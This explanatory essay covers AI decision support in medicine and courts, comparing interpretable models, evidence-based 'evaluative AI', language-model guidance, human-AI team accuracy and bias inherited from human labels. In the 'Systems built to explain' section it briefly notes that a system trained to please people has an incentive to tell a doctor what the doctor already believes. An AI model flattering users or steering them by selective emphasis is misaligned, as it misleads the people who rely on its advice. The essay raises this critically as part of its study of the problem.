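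The reply is weaker for text. Rudin and colleagues suggest "disentangled" networks, in which separate parts represent separate concepts, but they list disentanglement among the field's unsolved challenges. Their working examples also choose from a fixed set of labels. Summarising a patient's notes is far more open-ended, and it is not clear what an interpretable language model for that task would look like.

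### Evidence for the person's own hypotheses

2HELPS2B still gives the doctor a verdict, although the doctor can check it. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) argues that starting from the machine's verdict is a mistake, however well the software explains it.

Miller asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you the right decision, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster. This is weak evidence about what people want at work, since choosing Prudence in a lecture hall has no consequences, but it does highlight how odd it is that most decision-support software behaves like Bluster.

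Miller's alternative is called evaluative AI. The person names the hypotheses, and the system gives evidence for and against each one without necessarily recommending any. Miller illustrates it with a prototype for diagnosing skin lesions:

1. The software starts with seven possible diagnoses and highlights the three that it finds likely, without ranking them.
2. The doctor picks one to examine, say basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer.
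3. The software lists the evidence for it: the lesion is on the back, has a certain colour, shows scarring and sometimes bleeds.
4. It also lists the evidence against it: the lesion is asymmetric, itches and has recently changed colour.
5. The doctor examines other diagnoses in the same way and makes the decision.

One argument for this design is that it addresses the doctor's question, which is whether the patient has melanoma. Answering that requires an explanation of the lesion, whereas an ordinary explanation tells the doctor why the software produced the answer "melanoma".

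Another argument comes from research showing that experts tend to begin with an intuition and then test it. Miller wants software to support both steps. In a study of trainee anaesthetists that he cites, those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Software that justifies its own recommendation gives little help with that search.

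Miller also doubts that Rudin's models count as decision support, because the person still has to work out the options and trade-offs. This seems too harsh on the seizure score, which lets a doctor see at once how the risk would change if one finding were different. The criticism is fairer when applied to the score's scope, since it estimates only how likely a seizure is and doesn't help a doctor compare the possible causes of a patient's confusion.

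Evaluative AI still leaves some judgement to the machine. When the prototype highlights three of seven diagnoses, it in effect recommends against the other four. If the right diagnosis is among those four, the doctor will see the evidence for it only if they think to ask for it.

### Weight of evidence

To list evidence for and against a hypothesis, software needs a way to decide which side each finding belongs on and how much it matters. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use a measure called weight of evidence, in a system that they tested on people estimating house prices. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e,

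weight of evidence = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

P(e | h) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(e | not h) is the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. If the evidence is more common when the hypothesis is true, the ratio is above 1, the weight is positive and the evidence counts in favour of the hypothesis. If it is less common, the weight is negative and the evidence counts against the hypothesis. If it is equally common either way, the weight is zero.

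The logarithm lets people add the weights. By Bayes' rule, the log odds after seeing the evidence equal the log odds before, plus the sum of the weights.

Take an invented patient with chest pain. Among similar patients, 5% are having a heart attack, so the odds are 1 to 19. A blood test shows a raised marker that is ten times as common in patients who are having a heart attack as in those who are not. The electrical tracing of the heart is normal, which is half as common in heart attacks as otherwise. With logarithms to base 10, the calculation is as follows:

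| | Likelihood ratio | Weight | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tests | | | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Raised blood marker | 10 | +1.0 | 10 to 19 | 34% |
| Normal heart tracing | 0.5 | −0.3 | 5 to 19 | 21% |

An evaluative tool would show the doctor the two weights, one on each side, and could leave out the 21%. It might also replace the numbers with words, as in the seven-step scale Le and colleagues describe, which runs from "decisive against" to "decisive in favour".

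Adding the weights is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true. Among patients who are having a heart attack, a raised marker must not make a normal tracing more or less likely, and the same must hold among patients who are not. Suppose the hospital runs a second blood test that also has a ratio of 10, but measures the same damage and always agrees with the first. It adds no information, so on the blood tests alone the probability should stay at 34%. Adding its weight gives odds of 100 to 19, or a probability of 84%. Kong and colleagues' finding about people who count shared evidence twice applies equally to software that assumes independence.

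The seizure score uses much the same arithmetic, because each point multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7. But the algorithm set all the points together, so it could give fewer points to a finding that overlapped with another. Le and colleagues' model estimates each weight separately, which makes it easier to explain but more prone to double counting.

The weights also depend on what "not h" includes. Suppose the blood marker is also high in people with kidney disease. A hospital that treats many such patients will often see high levels in people who are not having a heart attack, so the ratio there will be lower than 10. The software could show a weight learned elsewhere without any sign that it is wrong for this hospital.

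A person can correct some errors of this kind. Le and colleagues give the example of a skin image in which dense hair carries a high weight although it is irrelevant to the diagnosis. A clinician who recognises this can ignore the hair, but only if the tool names its evidence in terms the clinician understands. Naming the evidence in an image takes an extra step, and *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that combines recognisable visual concepts with weights for and against different skin-cancer diagnoses.

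Hiding the model's verdict may not stop doctors from relying on it. If the diagnoses start out equally likely, the model's prediction is the one with the highest total weight, so a hurried doctor can compare the totals and treat the largest as a recommendation.

### Guidance from language models

Weights suit a short list of measured findings, but much of what doctors read is prose, which language models can also write. *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models* (Banerjee, Teso and Passerini, 2023) proposes using these models to give experts guidance instead of decisions.

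Banerjee and colleagues criticize a design called learning to defer, in which the machine decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. They warn that people may trust the machine's decisions too much, and that they get no help with the hard cases it passes on. Under the alternative, learning to guide, the machine describes what matters in every case and the person makes every decision.

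Their method, SLOG, starts with a language model that can already write captions for chest X-rays, then tries to make the captions more useful:

1. The model writes guidance for a small set of X-rays.
2. An expert scores each piece of guidance by how much it helps in reaching a diagnosis.
3. The researchers train a second, much smaller model, called the surrogate, to predict the expert's scores. Experts have little time, and the surrogate can score any amount of new guidance.
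4. They adjust the language model to lower its ordinary training loss (its error in producing text) minus λ times the surrogate's predicted score. The first part keeps the captions sensible, and the second rewards guidance that the expert would probably rate highly.
5. They repeat the process with new guidance and a newly trained surrogate.

The paper's experiment covers only the surrogate. Banerjee and colleagues calculated the scores from existing radiology reports, adding a point for each condition reported as present and subtracting one for each reported as absent. No expert scored any guidance. The researchers did not adjust the language model or ask anyone to make a diagnosis, so although SLOG's method is clear, its benefit to doctors is unknown. The surrogate's typical error was 0.1828, which they compare with a variance of 0.1817 in the scores. The surrogate predicted the scores well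 if that figure is strictly a variance, but did no better than guessing the average every time if it is a standard deviation.

Another difficulty with the recipe is that the expert's score measures whether guidance seemed helpful, and a confident, fluent caption may seem helpful even when it is wrong. A caption can also amount to a verdict. "Shadowing typical of pneumonia," for example, nearly gives the diagnosis, whereas "shadowing in the lower left lung" only describes the image.

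### Reasoning forward

Reasoning forward means starting with the facts and working towards an answer. Someone who receives a recommendation has to reason backward, from the answer to the facts that might support it. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, built one assistant for each direction and compared them on a simulated investment platform.

Participants built a portfolio for an imaginary, rather cautious 40-year-old, choosing from 31 funds. One assistant, RecommendAI, suggested funds to buy. The other, ExtendAI, asked participants to write down what they planned to do and why, then returned their text with its comments added in bold. For example, if a participant thought that two funds spread the risk, ExtendAI might comment that both held similar shares.

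ExtendAI fitted better into people's own thinking and led to slightly better portfolios. RecommendAI took less effort and gave people more new ideas, and participants split evenly over which they preferred. The study had only 21 participants and no single correct portfolio, so the difference in results is weak evidence. The more useful lesson is that comments on a person's plan can improve it but are less likely to reveal options the person hadn't considered.

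In *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) make the wider case for medicine. They say developers train most clinical models to mimic human decisions because this gives them something easy to measure. But such models may also copy the effects of anchoring and premature closure (settling on a diagnosis before considering all the necessary evidence).

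They also object that many models use only a snapshot of a patient's readings. A patient who is recovering and one who is getting worse can have identical readings at a given moment. A model given only those readings will make the same prediction for both, although one is nearly ready to go home and the other will soon need critical care. A display of the past day's readings would show the doctor the difference immediately.

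An example from neonatal intensive care shows what people can gain by asking experts for more than their answers. Nurses could often tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back, but they could not say how. Researchers studied individual incidents and worked out which signs the nurses had noticed, some of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the signs at other hospitals and turned them into a training course. Software that copied the nurses' judgments might have been just as accurate, but it would not have taught anyone what to look for.

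### What evidence-linked guidance requires

Guidance can sound well supported without giving the reader any means of checking it. To count as evidence-linked, each piece of guidance needs a claim, a located source and a stated relation between the two:

- **A claim** is a single statement that could turn out to be false. "This patient's breathing rate has risen since 2 a.m." is a claim, but "this patient needs attention" is too vague to check.
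- **A located source** is a particular observation, record or passage that the reader can find quickly. "The chart" is not specific enough. "The breathing rates at 2, 4 and 6 a.m., which were 16, 19 and 24" is.
- **A stated relation** tells the reader how the source bears on the claim. The source may establish the claim outright, make it more likely or count against it.

People most easily overlook how the evidence relates to the conclusion. The three readings show that the patient's breathing rate rose. This makes an infection more likely, but pain or anxiety could also raise the rate. If the software only attaches the readings to the words "possible infection", the nurse can confirm that the readings are real but still not know how strongly they support the diagnosis.

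The methods above meet these requirements to different degrees. Weight of evidence gives the relation most exactly, as long as the weights are right. The seizure score gives it in points, but the doctor has to find the relevant part of the recording unless the software marks it. SLOG doesn't require its captions to identify a part of the X-ray or indicate how strongly it supports their claims.

Even guidance that meets all three requirements can leave out a crucial fact, which is why Miller's insistence on evidence against each hypothesis matters. A nurse can check the three breathing rates in seconds, but cannot check a normal temperature or a clear chest X-ray that the software left out. A sound link to a source also does not prove that the software based its claim on that source.

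### Systems built to explain

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues apply the same distinction to AI in general in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world from observations instead of acting in it to imitate or please people. It would have two parts, one to generate theories that explain the data and one to answer questions using those theories. Both would track their uncertainty, so the system could keep several theories when the data did not decide between them.

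The Scientist AI proposal mainly aims to prevent harm from AI systems that pursue their own goals, but it is also relevant to everyday assistance. Training a system to please people gives it an incentive to tell a doctor what the doctor already believes, which training it to explain the data would, in principle, avoid. Still, the doctor would have to take a Scientist AI's probability on trust unless they could also see the theories and observations behind it.

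Companies that make general-purpose assistants have put a milder form of this aim into their rules. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives, to be wary of promoting its own views and to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. The constitution allows reliance that the person would approve of on reflection, such as when someone wants a piece of code but not a lesson in writing it. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI asks the assistant to help users make their own best decisions and not to steer them through manipulation or selective emphasis.

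Neither document forbids verdicts, and both leave the assistant to judge when help with the reasoning would serve a user better. That is hard to judge from a short message. A doctor who types "what dose?" may want a number, or may be about to make a mistake that a question from the assistant would reveal.

### What it costs

Evidence can mislead by what it leaves out, and it can also make a wrong answer more convincing, as when a mistaken diagnosis is shown with real readings. Miller cites research in which people who engaged with explanations became overconfident, even when the explanations contained no useful information.

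Readable models take more work to build. Rudin acknowledges that they need expert knowledge and heavy computation, and that many organisations have nobody trained to build them. Rudin and colleagues reported in 2021 that the best methods for building scores like 2HELPS2B could handle thousands of cases and tens of variables in about an hour, which is slow for a team that wants to adjust the model and try again. Rudin considers this extra work small compared with the harm a flawed model can do in a court or hospital. A company that sells the model may disagree, because it is hard to charge for three rules that anyone can copy.

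The user also has to work harder. Miller admits that evaluative AI is unlikely to reduce mental effort, and that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence as well. Miller hopes they will pay more attention to evidence about ideas of their own that they have chosen to examine. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) also notes that decision makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation.

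Reading evidence also takes time. If a nurse checks six patients every hour and the evidence takes three minutes longer to read than a percentage, the extra reading takes up 18 minutes of each hour that the nurse could spend at the bedside. Miller recommends evaluative AI for important, infrequent decisions that leave the person time to explore the options. A difficult diagnosis often fits that description, but an hourly check on a busy ward, though just as important, is frequent and hurried.

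## The case for tested systems that do not explain themselves

A nurse with no time to read a marked-up chart can still use a percentage if it is accurate. Some philosophers and doctors think accuracy is what matters in high-stakes decisions generally. In their view, a hospital should judge a system by how well it performs in careful tests, and a system that performs well need not explain itself. A stronger version of this view is that people should stay out of a decision if the system does better alone than with their help.

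### Treatments that nobody could explain

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London made an influential case for testing over explanation, which *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) sets out before replying to it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and still do not know why it works. Patients accept such treatments because trials show that they help. Human judgement is opaque too, since people are often mistaken about their own reasons and invent plausible ones afterwards.

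A plausible explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, but clinical trials showed that they were wrong.

London also argues that patients are harmed when developers give up any accuracy. Suppose an opaque system finds 95 of every 100 cancers and a readable one finds 90. A hospital that chooses the readable system misses five more cancers in every 100, so it needs evidence of some benefit that makes up for them. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models without such evidence "a lethal prejudice".

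The comparison with drugs is helpful but incomplete. A drug trial measures what happens to patients, whereas developers often test diagnostic software only on old records. Aspirin also works much the same way in the next hospital, while software may be used there on patients unlike those in its training data. Relying on systems that do not explain themselves therefore requires a lot of testing. Developers should define the exact decision a system is for, as regulators do for a drug, and test the system on patients from several places. They should then compare it with current care in a trial and keep checking it afterwards.

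One case shows why the exact decision matters. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The prediction was correct, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the network to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger.

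Supporters of readable models cite this as a mistake that a doctor could spot by reading the model. Supporters of testing reply that the network correctly predicted what it was trained to predict, and that nobody had tested it for deciding admissions. Both points are sound, but reading the model has an advantage here because a test on old records would not have revealed the danger, and a trial might have revealed it only by harming patients.

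### Why adding an explanation may not help

Babic and Cohen (2023) argue in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”* that a hospital cannot get the benefits of both accuracy and explanation by adding a post-hoc explanation to an accurate black box. Like Rudin, they object that the explanation comes from a second model that only approximates the first, and they show how this affects someone who relies on the explanation.

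In a hypothetical example, a law school admits applicants based on two numbers, their university grade average and score on the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. On 150 invented applicants, a simple weighted sum makes nine mistakes and a small neural network makes six. The network's boundary between admission and rejection is a curve, but the school explains it with a straight line that fits well near the average applicant. An applicant with an LSAT score of 175 would conclude from the line that a grade average of about 3.0 is enough, when the network requires about 3.4.

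A popular method called LIME reduces this error by fitting a separate line for each applicant, giving the most weight to similar cases. Babic and Cohen reply that the school then gives different applicants different accounts of the same rule. They compare it to a person who rejects a date for being under six feet tall and soon starts dating someone who is 5 feet 8. The comparison is a little unfair, because a curve has different slopes in different places. But an applicant can rely on a local line only for small changes.

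Babic and Cohen conclude that current post-hoc explanations often neither guide people's actions nor reveal the actual reasons for a decision. They prefer readable models where possible, but oppose a general legal duty to use them, partly because some of the most accurate systems cannot be made readable. If they are right, a hospital has to choose between a model it can read and one it can only test.

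### Accurate software and the people who use it

Hatherley and colleagues reply to London that accurate software benefits patients only if doctors respond to it well. Experts tend to reject software they find opaque, especially after seeing it make a mistake. Some doctors also want software to help them judge rather than give them the most accurate verdict. In one study Hatherley and colleagues cite, some pathologists wanted it only to point out suspicious areas of a slide, which they would then judge themselves.

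A less accurate system could lead its users to more accurate decisions. Suppose an opaque system is right 90% of the time. Its wary users end up right in 85% of the cases where it is right and 35% of those where it is wrong, so their accuracy is 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.35 = 0.80. A readable system is right only 85% of the time, but its users end up right in 92% of the cases where it is right and 50% of those where it is wrong, so their accuracy is 0.85 × 0.92 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.857.

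These figures are invented, and Hatherley and colleagues give no real case in which a clearer but less accurate system left patients healthier, but they do show that testing the software alone is not enough. London could accept this point and require trials of doctors and software together. However, such trials may show that doctors make good software worse, and a hospital could then solve the problem by using the software without the doctor.

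### When people make the result worse

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone:

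| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks, with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks, such as writing | +0.19 |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 |
| People better than AI alone | +0.46 |

The result for creation tasks rests on only 34 comparisons and could be zero. The last two rows matter more. In experiments with the same design, an AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI alone. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

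*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, repeats the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. On average, people with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. Results varied widely in both reviews, so the averages are weak evidence about any particular hospital or court.

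The experiments may underestimate what people could learn to do. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. A typical participant worked through 30 cases, with no practice. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in the studies with feedback, but none of the studies directly compared feedback with no feedback. Many doctors would not get such feedback at work either, because a patient who goes home with the wrong diagnosis may never return to the same doctor.

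How people interact with an AI may also matter. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people scored 16 to 24 percentage points higher when they could work interactively with an AI than when they worked alone. Their scores improved even on questions the AI could not solve by itself. In a second dataset, where people only received advice, their scores did not improve on the questions the AI got wrong.

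*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 52 clinical studies and found that AI helped clinicians, but that the two together rarely did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Two randomised trials with language models fit this pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes one from 2024, in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Physicians with a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 16 points above the unaided group.

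In the other trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians used a system that compared its own diagnosis with theirs and commented on where they agreed and disagreed. They scored 82% or 85%, depending on whether the clinician or the AI gave the first opinion, compared with 75% for clinicians using ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the assisted clinicians' scores. Working with the system this way closed much of the gap between the clinicians and the AI, but the trial gives no evidence that the clinicians improved on the AI.

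Other evidence suggests that doctors' knowledge is still useful. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* pooled diagnoses from physicians and language models on more than 2,000 written cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than individual physicians, single models, and groups of only physicians or only models. The physicians must therefore have known things that the models did not. This suggests that much of the loss in other studies comes from how a person combines two opinions. Written cases favour the AI, because someone has already examined the patient and written down what might matter.

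### How double counting favours the AI alone

Kong and colleagues showed that a person who counts shared evidence twice can become less accurate with an AI's help. Researchers call this mistake of treating overlapping sources as independent correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically how it can also leave the assisted person less accurate than the AI alone. Kong and Lyu worked on both papers.

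Take a doctor who is estimating how severe an illness is. Many clues bear on the answer, each equally informative and each with its own random error. The doctor has 12 clues, and also knows how severe the illness usually is, which is worth another 12. The AI has 12 clues, but the doctor already has eight of them. The model then works as follows:

1. The doctor and the AI each average their own clues to get an estimate.
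2. The doctor combines the usual severity, the doctor's own estimate and the AI's estimate, giving each a weight in proportion to the clues behind it. The doctor acts as if there were 36 clues in all.
3. There are really only 28. The eight shared clues count twice, so an error in one of them has twice the influence of an error in any other clue, and the usual severity counts for too little.
4. The assisted doctor's average squared error is 1/T + 2λτ/T². Here τ is the precision of the AI's estimate (how little random error it contains), T is the total precision that the doctor believes the combined estimate has, and λ is the share of the AI's clues that the doctor already had.

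The first part of the formula is the error the doctor would make if no clues overlapped. The second part is the penalty for overlap, and it disappears when λ is zero. If we count 12 clues as a precision of 1 and keep λ at two-thirds, the errors come out as follows, with the lowest of the three realistic options in bold:

| AI's clues | Shared with the doctor | Doctor alone | Assisted doctor | AI alone | Ideal use of both estimates |
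|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | **0.50** | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.50 | **0.48** | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 15 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | **0.44** | 0.43 |

The weakest AI makes the doctor slightly worse, even though its estimate contains new information. The AI starts to help once it has more than eight clues. Above about 13, the AI alone does better than the assisted doctor, although the doctor may still have clues that the AI lacks. In the last row the doctor has two such clues, and a doctor who combined the estimates perfectly would still do better than the AI. The case for leaving the doctor out therefore depends on the doctor's mistake in combining the estimates.

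Even a weak AI helps if the doctor already has less than half of its clues. But if the doctor has more than three-quarters of them (the exact cut-off depends on the other values), the assisted doctor is never the best option, and the decision should go to either the doctor or the AI, whichever is better alone.

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people's habits stay the same. That conclusion holds only if the AI can get enough information. In the example, an AI that could never get more than 12 clues would not reach the threshold of 13. A system that reads only the electronic record may likewise never get enough information if much of what matters is visible only at the bedside.

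When the two sources are independent, their agreement can be much stronger evidence than either one alone. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them assesses a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both assess the patient independently and both flag it, the chance is 83.1%.

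There is some evidence that experts make this mistake. Amin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and others in which AI predictions worsened radiologists' diagnoses in some circumstances, because the radiologists combined the predictions with their own information imperfectly. Training might help, and so might a screen that separates the AI's new information from what the doctor already knows. The second remedy is a reason to show the AI's evidence, since a doctor who sees only "80% likely" cannot tell that the figure rests mostly on the X-ray they have just read.

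### Dividing the cases

If combining two opinions causes the trouble, a hospital could avoid it by giving each case to either the doctor or the AI. Learning to defer does this by training the system to estimate, for each case, whether it or the person is more likely to be wrong.

Suppose an AI is right on 98% of 800 easy scans and 60% of 200 hard ones, while a radiologist is right on 90% of the easy scans and 75% of the hard ones. Alone, the AI gets 904 of the 1,000 scans right and the radiologist gets 870. If the AI reads the easy scans and the radiologist reads the hard ones, they get 934 right, and the radiologist reads 800 fewer scans.

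Experiments give this approach some support. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, though the studies may have differed in other ways. The 2024 review found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance. Their average gain of 0.22 over the better of the person or AI alone could easily have been chance.

Banerjee and colleagues object that the person gets no help with the hard cases, and this objection is serious. The radiologist in the example is wrong on a quarter of the hard scans, and the system passes them on without its findings. Adding the system's verdict might not help, since it is right on only 60% of these scans. Marking the relevant areas of the scan might be more useful, so a hospital could automate the easy cases and offer interpretable assistance on the rest.

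Amin and colleagues also criticise these methods for treating the person's behaviour as fixed. A radiologist who sees only difficult scans may come to expect disease more often, or may tire faster. The 75% figure comes from a radiologist who reads every kind of scan, and it may not hold for one who reads only the hard ones.

### Decisions that stay with a person

Law and professional ethics limit how far hospitals and courts can hand decisions over to AI systems, even those that test well. European Union data-protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, with exceptions such as explicit consent. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled that judges may consider COMPAS scores at sentencing but may not let the scores determine the sentence.

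Medical Economics quotes the American College of Physicians' position that AI should "complement and not supplant" clinicians' decisions. The same article warns that once an AI is reliably better than physicians at a task, putting a physician back in tends to make outcomes worse. It bases this warning on the 2024 meta-analysis, but most of the experiments in that analysis were not medical. The evidence therefore supports running trials for each task, but does not yet support removing physicians in general.

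Courts have more at stake than accuracy. Babic and Cohen tentatively suggest that the law might ban opaque models where democratic freedoms or procedural justice are involved. A prisoner refused parole wants to know what to change before the next hearing, and someone who suspects discrimination needs the actual reasons to challenge them. A test showing that the system is right 95% of the time doesn't give either of them that information.

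Banning opaque models is different from requiring a person to decide. A short list of rules that anyone could read and dispute could comply with the ban with no judge involved. A judge who approves every score from a black box would satisfy the requirement, but the defendant would still not know the reasons for their score.

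## What a system inherits when it learns from human judgements

Keeping a person in charge of a decision does little good if the software has learned to make the same mistakes as that person. Suppose 1,000 patients come to an emergency department with symptoms that could mean a heart attack. Fifty of them are having one, and the doctors catch 40. A developer trains software on the doctors' diagnoses until it reproduces every one. Its measured accuracy is 100%, yet it misses the same 10 heart attacks. A better system that also found eight of those 10 would get a lower score, because the developer would check it against the doctors' diagnoses and count the eight as false alarms.

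Judgemental bootstrapping can produce a model that outperforms the expert it copies, depending on the kind of error the expert makes. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* is therefore not quite right to conclude that, in general, developers who treat clinicians' assessments as the truth limit their systems to current clinicians' performance.

Suppose the misses are random, so that each doctor has an 80% chance of recognising any of the 50 heart attacks and may miss one today that the same doctor would have caught yesterday. Software that learns from many doctors and gives the answer most of them would give will catch all 50. Now suppose every doctor catches the 40 patients who have chest pain and sends home the 10 who don't. The software will recommend sending those 10 home too, and adding more doctors to the training data will only make it more confident in that recommendation.

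Researchers can measure random error by asking several doctors about the same patient and seeing how often they disagree. Errors that the doctors share produce no disagreement, so researchers have to find them by comparing the doctors' answers with something other than doctors' judgements.

### Testing for heart attacks

Obermeyer and Mullainathan, in *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, made such a comparison with data from 246,265 emergency visits between 2012 and 2015. They trained a model to predict whether a test would find a blocked coronary artery, using 16,381 pieces of information about each patient. They left out people aged 80 or over, nursing-home residents and the seriously ill, because a doctor might reasonably decide not to treat them. They trained the model on three-quarters of the sample and reported results for the rest.

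Tests found a problem in 14.3% of the patients whom doctors had tested. Among those the model rated least risky, the rate was 1.6%, and testing cost about $1.35 million for each year of life gained. Among those it rated most risky, the rate was 52%, and testing cost about $46,000 for each year of life gained. Yet doctors had not tested 45% of all the patients whom the model rated most risky.

The first of these findings is fairly secure. Doctors tested many people whom the model would have rated as low-risk, and the test results show that those ratings were right. The second finding is harder to establish because the untested patients have no results. The doctors may have seen something reassuring in them that was not in the model's data.

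A doctor sees 100 hypothetical patients with identical records. Forty look grey and sweaty, and the doctor tests all of them and finds blocked arteries in 20. The other 60 look well, and the doctor tests none of them, although six have a blockage. A model trained on the test results predicts a 50% chance of blockage for everyone with this record. The true rate is 26% for the whole group and 10% for the untested patients. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. Past decisions determine which outcomes get into the data, and the people who made those decisions may have used information that isn't in the data.

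Obermeyer and Mullainathan also found that 15.6% of untested patients at high predicted risk had a serious heart problem or died within 30 days of the visit, compared with a clinical threshold of 2%. But doctors might have known about the danger and decided that a test would not help. So the researchers looked at high-risk patients who had not received even the cheap tests that doctors order at the slightest suspicion. About 19% had no electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and 4.9% of these patients later had a serious heart problem or died. About 41% had no troponin test, which measures a marker of heart damage in the blood, and 6.6% of them later had a serious heart problem or died. In these cases, the doctors probably never suspected a heart attack.

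The most convincing evidence comes from a natural experiment. Some shifts of triage staff, who first assess arriving patients, send more people for testing than others, and which shift a patient gets is largely chance. Across all patients, the extra testing did not appear to reduce heart attacks or deaths. But among the 1–2% of patients with the highest predicted risk, those who arrived on a high-testing shift were 32% less likely to die in the following year, so the model had identified people whom testing could save.

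The doctors also made systematic errors, giving too much weight to symptoms, especially chest pain, and too little to laboratory results and vital signs. Their decisions looked more like the output of a model with 50 variables than of one with 16,381. Obermeyer and Mullainathan estimate that hospitals should keep only 38% of their existing tests and add new ones equal to 16% of the old total. Software trained to copy these doctors' decisions would have learned to give chest pain too much weight, and would have done so more consistently than they did.

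### Comparing an algorithm with judges

Bail decisions create the same gap in the data, because nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date or committed a crime if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on the outcomes of defendants whom New York City judges had released, then tested whether it could make better decisions than the judges.

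The researchers used the fact that courts there assign cases to judges more or less at random, and that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter judge releases 80 of another 100 similar defendants. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes they know. They let the algorithm choose 10 of them to jail, count how many of the remaining 80 got into trouble, and compare that with the count for the strict judge's 80. Each group of 100 then has 20 people jailed, and the researchers never need to guess what a jailed person would have done.

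In Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation of a full policy, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. It could do so while reducing racial disparities. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, which is the risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law. These figures are less certain than the comparison between lenient and strict judges, because the simulation has to estimate outcomes for jailed defendants from those of similar defendants who were released.

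The judges made large errors, releasing nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest. Still, a judge may care about things that the algorithm was not predicting, such as whether a defendant has children to look after. Kleinberg and colleagues checked several such aims, including preventing violent crime, and the algorithm still did better than the judges, but no such check can cover every aim a judge might properly have.

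### What a knee X-ray grade leaves out

Experts can also share an error because they all use the same scale. The Kellgren–Lawrence scale for knee X-rays dates from the 1950s and came from research on white British patients. Black patients in the United States report considerably more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. This may be because stress or other causes outside the knee add to their pain, or because the grade doesn't reflect some cause inside the knee.

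*Machine learning for healthcare that matters* recommends a study that tested these explanations as an example for the field. The researchers had 36,369 observations of the knees of 4,172 US patients. They trained a neural network to predict from an X-ray how much pain the patient reported in that knee, and tested it on 1,295 patients whose X-rays it had not seen. They then compared its score with the radiologists' grade. Pain was on a 100-point scale:

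| Adjusting for | Variation in pain explained | Remaining gap between Black and other patients | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 10.6 points | – |
| Radiologist's grade | 10% | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Network's score | 16% | 6.1 points | 43% |

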